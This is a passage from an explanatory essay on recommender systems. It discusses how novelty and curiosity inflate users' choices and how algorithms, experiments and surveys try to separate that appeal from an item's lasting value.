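The system tracks the region where the user's true weights could lie and uses each choice between two items to narrow it. Suppose it knows only that a listener's weight on melancholy is between −1 and 1, and it offers two tracks that differ only in melancholy. If an informed listener picks the sadder track, the weight must be above zero, which removes half of the range. If inexperience could have shifted the choice by as much as 0.4, the system can conclude only that the weight is above −0.4, which removes 30 percent of the range. If inexperience could have shifted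 it by 1 or more, the choice rules out nothing.

Their algorithm, RAES, therefore calculates how much a choice between two items could rule out before offering the pair to the user. If the choice could rule out enough, RAES offers the pair and cuts the region. Otherwise, it leaves the region unchanged and shows the user items from the part of the catalogue they know least, so that their later choices will be more reliable. After a set number of rounds, it recommends the item that its estimate ranks highest.

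The system needs only a limit on how far inexperience can distort a user's choice, and that limit has to shrink quickly enough as the user gains experience. Unlike several methods in the previous section, it works without information about how the user learns or whether uncertainty attracts or repels them. Pleasure in novelty would fit within the same limit if it faded at least as fast as the limit shrank, so the system would not count it as lasting value.

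With *d* features and *T* rounds, the total loss is at most of order *d*²*T*<sup>1/2+γ</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. γ ranges from zero to just under one half, and is larger for users who learn slowly or whose choices depend more on uncertainty. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on the average loss per round falls to a tenth if γ is zero, but only to about a quarter if γ is 0.2.

In simulations with up to 20 features, RAES lost less than three earlier methods for learning from pairwise choices. One of those methods did reasonably well with users who had broad experience, but much worse with users who knew some kinds of item far better than others, such as a jazz listener who is new to fado. The guarantee for RAES also assumes a catalogue varied enough that the system can find two items that differ in almost any way it needs to test, but a real catalogue may have no two tracks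 that differ only in melancholy.

### When the user knows more than the system

*Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) considers the opposite case, in which users are experts. Its example is a navigation app. The app has current traffic data, while local drivers know which roads are dangerous. The app gets no data on how a trip went, but it records whether drivers take the route it recommends.

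Suppose the app estimates that a local driver would drive between 0 and 10 minutes longer to avoid the danger on a back road. It guesses 5, and recommends the road whenever traffic makes it more than 5 minutes faster. Drivers don't see the exact saving, but they know that it averages 9 minutes when the app recommends the road. A driver who follows the recommendation therefore only narrows the range to 0–9, while a driver who refuses narrows it to 9–10. Komiyama and Noda prove that with this kind of recommendation, a refusal always cuts the remaining range by more than half, and following the recommendation never does.

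But drivers soon stop refusing. Once the range is 4–6, every driver follows the recommendation and the app gets no more information, even if its estimate of 5 is wrong. Komiyama and Noda therefore warn against judging a recommender by how often people follow its recommendations.

The proposed solution is a third message, in which the app tells the driver that the two routes are about equally good. If the app sends it when the back road is about 5 minutes faster, the driver's choice shows whether avoiding the danger is worth more or less than 5 minutes to them. That halves the range, and a wrong choice loses little because the routes are nearly equal. Over 10,000 simulated drivers, the total loss was 11.82 with simple recommendations and 0.127 with the third message. Similarly, a music service that expects a listener to value fado and jazz about equally could offer both without marking either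 as its top pick.

This works only if the choice reflects knowledge that the service lacks. Someone who has never heard fado knows much less about it than a local driver knows about the roads, but films may be closer to the driver's case. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) examines a prompt on the film site MovieLens that asks people how they would rate a film they have not seen, and finds that they predict their own ratings better than the recommender does. Turning down an unseen film can therefore be evidence of taste. However, the paper also cites research in which showing people a predicted rating pulled their ratings towards it, and predicting a rating themselves might have a similar effect.

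### Experiments with real people

Chan, Yao, Komiyama and their colleagues tested their algorithms on simulated users, and more recent work on uncertain users often does too. *Entropy Guided Diversification and Preference Elicitation in Agentic Recommendation Systems* (2026) presents a shopping assistant that asks questions when a request is vague and varies its suggestions if uncertainty remains, but the shoppers in its tests were simulated from real reviews.

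Experiments with real people have tested parts of the problem. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six slot machines for 30 rounds at a time, alone and with each of four algorithms. In the assisted games, players named their choice, saw the algorithm's suggestion and then made a final decision. They switched to the suggested machine only about 4 percent of the time, or roughly once per game.

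The suggestions had a larger effect on later choices. When playing alone, people took an average of 5.4 rounds to try a machine that the best algorithm would have suggested, but fewer than two when they could see its suggestions. A recommender that counted only immediate acceptances would fail to measure this effect and might later record the result of its own suggestion as a spontaneous interest.

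An algorithm that performed better alone did not always help people more. One that explored very little had an average loss of 36 alone, compared with 23 for a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm, but people did about equally well with either. Many people did best with an algorithm that explored in a similar way to them. The experiment supports the idea that people learn from suggestions, but it did not test whether a system can infer values from choices alone, because these algorithms had access to the payouts.

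Chan and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues in both of their models, assume that an option's true value stays fixed while the user learns about it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*. Their 316 participants each read 50 comics from five series and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 9. One group of 40 switched series after every comic, while another group of 38 read the same comics in blocks of ten from one series. The group that kept switching rated three of the five series clearly higher, by 0.29 to 0.57 points.

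People who read comics less than daily preferred switching for every series, by 0.55 to 1.48 points, while daily readers preferred to stay with one series at a time. Each subgroup had only about 20 people. The order of the series was also fixed, so some of the difference could come from people tiring of the whole task. But the pattern matters for Yao and colleagues' two-phase algorithm, because its first phase mostly offers the same item until the user rejects it. An occasional reader might reject a series because they had just read eight comics from it, even if they would value it highly in a more varied mix.

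Recommendations can also affect enjoyment more directly. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people saw a system's prediction of whether they would like a song, then heard the song and rated it. The predictions influenced ratings even for songs people already liked or disliked, and a prediction of dislike lowered ratings more when people trusted the system. If a trusted service tells a jazz listener that they probably won't like fado, that prediction may partly cause the low rating that follows.

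## When the taste for novelty is itself a preference

The corrections described so far treat the extra appeal of a new item as an error to remove. One objection is that people also want surprise, variety and discovery for their own sake. A listener who plays something unfamiliar every evening may enjoy the unfamiliarity itself, and a service that discounts every first play could respond by offering only familiar music.

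There is good evidence that people want variety. O'Brien (2019) notes that people looking for enjoyment generally prefer something new to something they have already tried. *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, 1999) reports experiments in which people switched to options they enjoyed less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite. In retrospect, though, people tended to judge varied sequences more favourably than sequences of favourites alone.

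A service might therefore have to choose between what a listener enjoys at the time and what they are later glad to have heard, though the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *A Variety of Effects*, re-analysed the results and found that variety affected enjoyment more strongly than the original analysis suggested. They propose that people may remember varied sequences fondly because of what it was like to consume them.

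A taste for novelty can also rest on a mistake. O'Brien argues that people may avoid a repeat because they assume the familiar has nothing left to offer, and so miss enjoyment they could have had. In that case, the listener underestimates the jazz, which makes the fado seem better by comparison.

### Separating the appetite from the item

Wanting new things is different from valuing each new thing, and a model can include both. If a listener plays several tracks in an evening and *k* of them are new, one simple version is

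$$\text{value of the evening} = \sum_i v_i + A(k)$$

Here *v* is the lasting value of each track, and *A* is the listener's appetite for novelty, meaning what they gain from having *k* new tracks in the mix. The pleasure of a track's novelty fades as the track becomes familiar, but the listener still has an appetite for the next new one.

In an invented example, a listener values familiar jazz at 3, and unfamiliar tracks have an average lasting value of 2.5. Novelty adds 0.7 to the first new track of the evening and 0.3 to the second. The first is worth 3.2, more than the jazz, but the second is worth only 2.8, so the service should play one new track each evening.

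| What the service plays in that place | Total value |
|---|---|
| Jazz every evening | 30.0 |
| The same fado track every evening | 25.7 |
| A different new track every evening | 32.0 |

The first service corrected its estimate for the fado track but did not account for the listener's taste for novelty. The second detected that taste but attributed the 0.7 to the fado track, so it kept playing the track after it was no longer new. Removing novelty inflation from the track's estimate is therefore right even for a listener who loves novelty, as long as the service also records that taste.

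A listener's appetite for novelty should be easier to estimate than the value of any one track, because it affects every first play. If a listener's choices imply that, across several hundred tracks, a first play is worth on average 0.7 more than later ones, the excess probably reflects the listener more than the tracks. Some of it may still come from a habit of expecting too much, or from an information bonus like the one in Christian's restaurant experiment. A listener with a large information bonus also wants new tracks, but mainly to find favourites.

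### A formula for curiosity

Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, present a recommender with separate terms for relevance and curiosity. They start from a 1994 theory by George Loewenstein, according to which people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Someone who knows nothing about a subject cannot notice that anything is missing. The formula uses three quantities:

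- The information gap *d* is the distance between an item and a summary of what the user has consumed, on a map that the model learns.
- The surrounding knowledge *f* runs from 0 to 1, and rises with the number of similar items the user has already consumed.
- The reference gap τ is the average gap of the items the user has consumed, with more weight on recent ones.

Curiosity is then

$$C = f\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-\tau(1-f))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

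where σ sets how quickly curiosity falls away on either side of its peak. The peak is at a gap of τ(1 − *f*), so it moves closer as people learn more about a subject and further away after an adventurous week. Li and Tuzhilin derive this exact curve from five axioms based on the theory and four extra assumptions about its shape. The axioms alone would allow infinitely many curves.

Suppose a fado track has a gap of 2 and σ is 1.2.

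| Listener | *f* | τ | Most appealing gap | Curiosity about the fado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows some related music | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Knows little related music | 0.2 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.12 |
| Knows some, but has lately played only familiar music | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Knows no related music | 0 | 4 | None | 0 |

The measure covers only items the user has not yet consumed, so curiosity about a track ends with the first play. It also rests on the assumption that curiosity does not depend on how useful the missing information would be. Both choices help separate curiosity from lasting value.

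The recommender ranks items by

$$\text{score} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat r + \alpha\, w\, C$$

where *r̂* is the relevance predicted by an ordinary recommendation model, *w* is how strongly this user responds to curiosity, and α is the weight the platform gives to curiosity. To estimate *w*, Li and Tuzhilin measure how much the user's past engagement rose with *C* when predicted relevance stayed the same.

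The ordinary model learns relevance from engagement, so *r̂* already includes some of the curiosity behind past clicks, and adding *wC* can count it twice. A service designed to provide lasting value could instead use *w* to subtract the estimated effect of curiosity from first clicks before training the relevance model. The formula also does not allow *w* to be negative, so it cannot represent someone who dislikes unfamiliar items.

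### Checking the formula against what people report

Li and Tuzhilin tested the measure by showing 15 film recommendations to each of 300 people, 283 of whom passed an attention check. Participants saw each film's poster, title, genre and a short description, and rated their curiosity from one to seven.

Curiosity rose and then fell as the gap grew. It peaked at a gap of 2.80 when participants had little surrounding knowledge about a film, and at 1.87 when they had more. Films about which they had almost no surrounding knowledge scored only 1.41. An imagined film as similar as possible to one the participant already loved scored 1.48.

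People tended to be less curious about a film the more unfamiliar it seemed to them (a correlation of −0.36). The correlation might differ for an ordinary list of recommendations, because the researchers chose many of the films for being remote from what participants knew. Still, it is evidence against treating a taste for novelty as a fixed bonus for anything new. A service that added such a bonus would recommend many items that even curious people don't want to try.

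The evidence that this formula beats simpler ones is weaker. Its correlation with reported curiosity was 0.636 when the researchers used the gap levels they had designed into the survey, compared with 0.589 to 0.611 for three existing measures. A recommender would have to compute the gaps, and when the main version of the model did this, the correlation was 0.598, below two of the three existing measures. Representing the films another way raised it to 0.621. The formula also has a peak that moves with knowledge, which the existing measures lack, and this may be the better reason to prefer it.

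Participants answered before watching anything, so the survey validates a measure of how much people want to know more about a film. It has no evidence on whether people were glad to have watched the films that made them curious.

### What a gain in engagement shows

In 2021, Li and Tuzhilin ran a one-month live test on one of Asia's largest video-streaming platforms. They randomly assigned 516,201 viewers to either the existing system or one that added a simplified version of the curiosity term. Over nearly 27 million recommendations, the new system raised the click rate by 2.75 percentage points and the share of recommendations that led to a finished video by 1.97 points. Viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation. The platform then adopted the new system.

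The gain in viewing time is surprisingly large for so few extra clicks. Per 100 recommendations, viewers made about three more clicks and watched 71 more minutes, but the average video lasted only about three minutes. The extra clicks would account for roughly eight of the 71 minutes. The rest would have to come from people choosing longer videos or watching more of each one, so the new system may have changed the kind of video people watched as well as how curious they were.

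The test is strong evidence that a recommender can use curiosity to increase engagement, but much weaker evidence that viewers were better off, because engagement is the signal in doubt. If curiosity makes people click on things they turn out not to value, a system that targets curiosity will get more clicks whether or not its recommendations are good. The rise in finished videos is somewhat more reassuring, though finishing a three-minute video takes little commitment. In the Deezer data, whether someone finished a new song barely predicted how often they would come back to it.

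Li and Tuzhilin report no measure of later or stated satisfaction. The platform could have checked whether the extra views were worth having by asking a random sample of viewers in both groups about videos they had watched a week earlier.

The effect on the click rate was 11.46 points higher for people under 30 than for people who had not given their age, but 13.84 points lower for people over 60. Since the average gain was only 2.75 points and fewer than a quarter of viewers were over 60, the system almost certainly lowered even the click rate in that group. The estimated *w* for these viewers was probably too high, because a value of zero would have ranked items by relevance alone.

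### Helping users explore and helping the platform explore

*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from Google, came closer to measuring lasting benefit. It distinguishes exploration that helps users discover new interests from exploration that reduces the system's uncertainty. The researchers tested two ways to encourage the first kind on a platform with billions of users.

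One method simply spread recommendations more evenly over the catalogue. The other changed the reward that the system learned from:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 4R & \text{if the user responded well to an item on an unfamiliar topic} \\ R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *R* adds up the user's positive responses from that item onwards, with less weight on later ones. An unfamiliar item that the user ignored earned nothing extra. A discovery that led to further activity earned more than a click with no further activity, which gives some protection against rewarding idle curiosity.

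| | Original system | Even spread | Rewarded discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of topics | 0.784 | 0.861 | 0.860 |
| Accuracy | 0.070 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Share of recommendations that were both unfamiliar and welcome | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Overall enjoyment in the live test | – | No significant gain | Significant gain |

The two methods produced almost the same variety, but only the one that rewarded successful discoveries raised the platform's main measure of enjoyment. This fits the view that people want good new things more than newness in general. However, the even-spread method also lost more accuracy, which might explain the difference instead.

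Over six weeks, people whose system rewarded discoveries engaged with more topics than the control group, and the difference grew. They also came back on more days. When Chen and colleagues added a marker that helped the system keep track of successful discoveries, return visits rose further, and more occasional users became regular ones. Frequent return visits are better evidence of a lasting benefit than clicks, but Chen and colleagues do not explain how the platform measured enjoyment. A topic also counted as "unfamiliar" if the user had not engaged with it in the past seven days, so some of the benefit may have come from reviving old interests.

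In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how a short-video platform explores videos with few views to find good ones. To measure this, they split the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5 percent of users explored 5 percent of the videos. Otherwise, a video discovered by one group would also have reached the other.

Reserving some places for recent or little-seen videos increased the number that later succeeded without this help. The number of videos with more than 1,000 positive interactions within a week rose by 58.5 percent, and the number passing much higher thresholds within three months rose by about half. In a separate four-week experiment, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time.

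"Satisfied" here means that a model trained on satisfaction surveys predicted a good answer. This is a better measure than clicks, but it is still a prediction. Linking the two experiments also requires an assumption, because hiding videos at random removes ones that were already popular, whereas exploration adds ones that few people had seen. In a further six-week test, a system that explored videos whose appeal was uncertain steadily increased the number of satisfied daily users.

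Users don't need a taste for novelty to benefit from exploration. Someone who wants only jazz also benefits if the platform finds more good jazz. The system in the six-week test explored where its predictions were uncertain, mainly among recent and less popular videos, and those predictions can be uncertain even for a video on a subject the viewer knows well. The 1.25 percent rise in the number of topics people engaged with suggests that some users also discovered new interests, but the test could not separate that benefit from the benefit of a better catalogue.

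### How much novelty, and who decides?

Even people who like novelty can have too much of it. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) define exploration saturation as the point at which more exploration no longer benefits a user. In the invented example, this comes after one new track an evening. To look for this point in film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm, the researchers sorted recommendation lists from least to most varied and checked how often each list contained the item that the user chose next.

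More variety often did not steadily improve results. With one standard model on the Last.fm data, success fell steadily as variety rose, while with another it rose at first and then levelled off. Users with short histories appeared to reach saturation earliest. Ayiku and colleagues conclude that services should adapt the amount of exploration to each user.

That advice is sensible, but the study is weak evidence for it. The users never saw these lists, so they could not have tired of them. A varied list can also miss a person's next choice because it spreads its guesses more widely. The method places a user's saturation point at the first step where success fails to rise. If a user has so few records that neither of the first two groups of lists contains a correct guess, success has not risen and the method classifies that user as saturated immediately, even if they have a large appetite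 for novelty.

Another approach is to let people choose how much novelty they get. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) proposes a film recommender with a setting that controls how much of the list comes from kinds of film the user rarely watches. At the original setting of two-thirds, a list of ten would contain six such films.

The test used 300 simulated users based on real rating histories, and a language model chose between a list with exploration and one without. With histories of 50 films and lists of five, it chose the exploratory list 72.7 percent of the time. With histories of ten films and lists of ten, it did so 37.7 percent of the time. But the lists it chose between were both poor at predicting what people liked. In the first case, 1 percent of the exploratory lists and 3 percent of the others contained a film that the real user had gone on to rate highly, compared with 74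 percent for a standard method. No real person used the setting, and Bianchi accepts that the method needs better ranking and tests with people.

### Testing for lasting value and for appetite

Repeat use is the most direct evidence of an item's lasting value, but it can fail to reflect a taste for novelty. A listener who enjoyed 50 new tracks in a year and never replayed any may have wanted exactly that. Repeat use is also uninformative for news and most films, because even a satisfied user rarely returns to the same item. A service can instead check whether the user later chooses something else by the same author or in the same genre.

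Whether people return to the service depends on both how good the items are and how well it satisfies their taste for novelty, so returns are a useful overall measure in a randomised test. They cannot show which item brought people back, and people may also return because they are still curious. Six weeks may be too short to rule this out, as Facebook's long experiment with clickbait suggests.

Researchers can survey people after they consume an item and ask separately whether it was new to them and whether they valued it. Binst and Smets (2026) developed a questionnaire about lucky discoveries in *The Serendiptionnaire*. It distinguishes "refreshing" content, such as something new or unusual for the user, from "enriching" content, which benefits the user in some way. They argue that the novelty scale researchers often use instead does not separate worthwhile discoveries from merely unfamiliar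 items. They revised the questions over 27 interviews until people understood them as intended. These revisions make the answers easier to interpret, but they do not show that the answers predict what people will still value months later.

Surveys work best alongside behavioural data. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes a user study that counts the categories people browse in 15 minutes and asks whether they found unexpected content interesting. A high count with low ratings would suggest fruitless searching. In *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*, Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues surveyed MovieLens users about films, including whether they had expected to enjoy a film before first watching it. Comparing that answer with a later rating gives a rough measure of mistaken expectations, although people may misremember what they expected.

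Few people may answer surveys, however. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports very low engagement with weekly surveys on a news platform. The timing of a survey also matters. If people enjoy a varied month less at the time but remember it more fondly, a survey after each track and a survey at the end of the month could favour different services.

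The most direct evidence of how much novelty a person wants is the setting they choose for it, because they choose it without a tempting new item in front of them. But many people never change a default, and some will try a new control just because it is new. A service should therefore give more weight to a choice that someone has kept for several months than to one they have just made.

People also choose better between settings they have tried. A music service could give each listener a month with one new track in ten and a month with three in ten, in random order, and then ask which setting they want to keep. Their replays over the following months would provide separate evidence of how much they like the tracks. If someone kept the higher setting for a year but rarely replayed anything it introduced, the service should continue offering new music without raising its estimate of how much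 they like any of those tracks.
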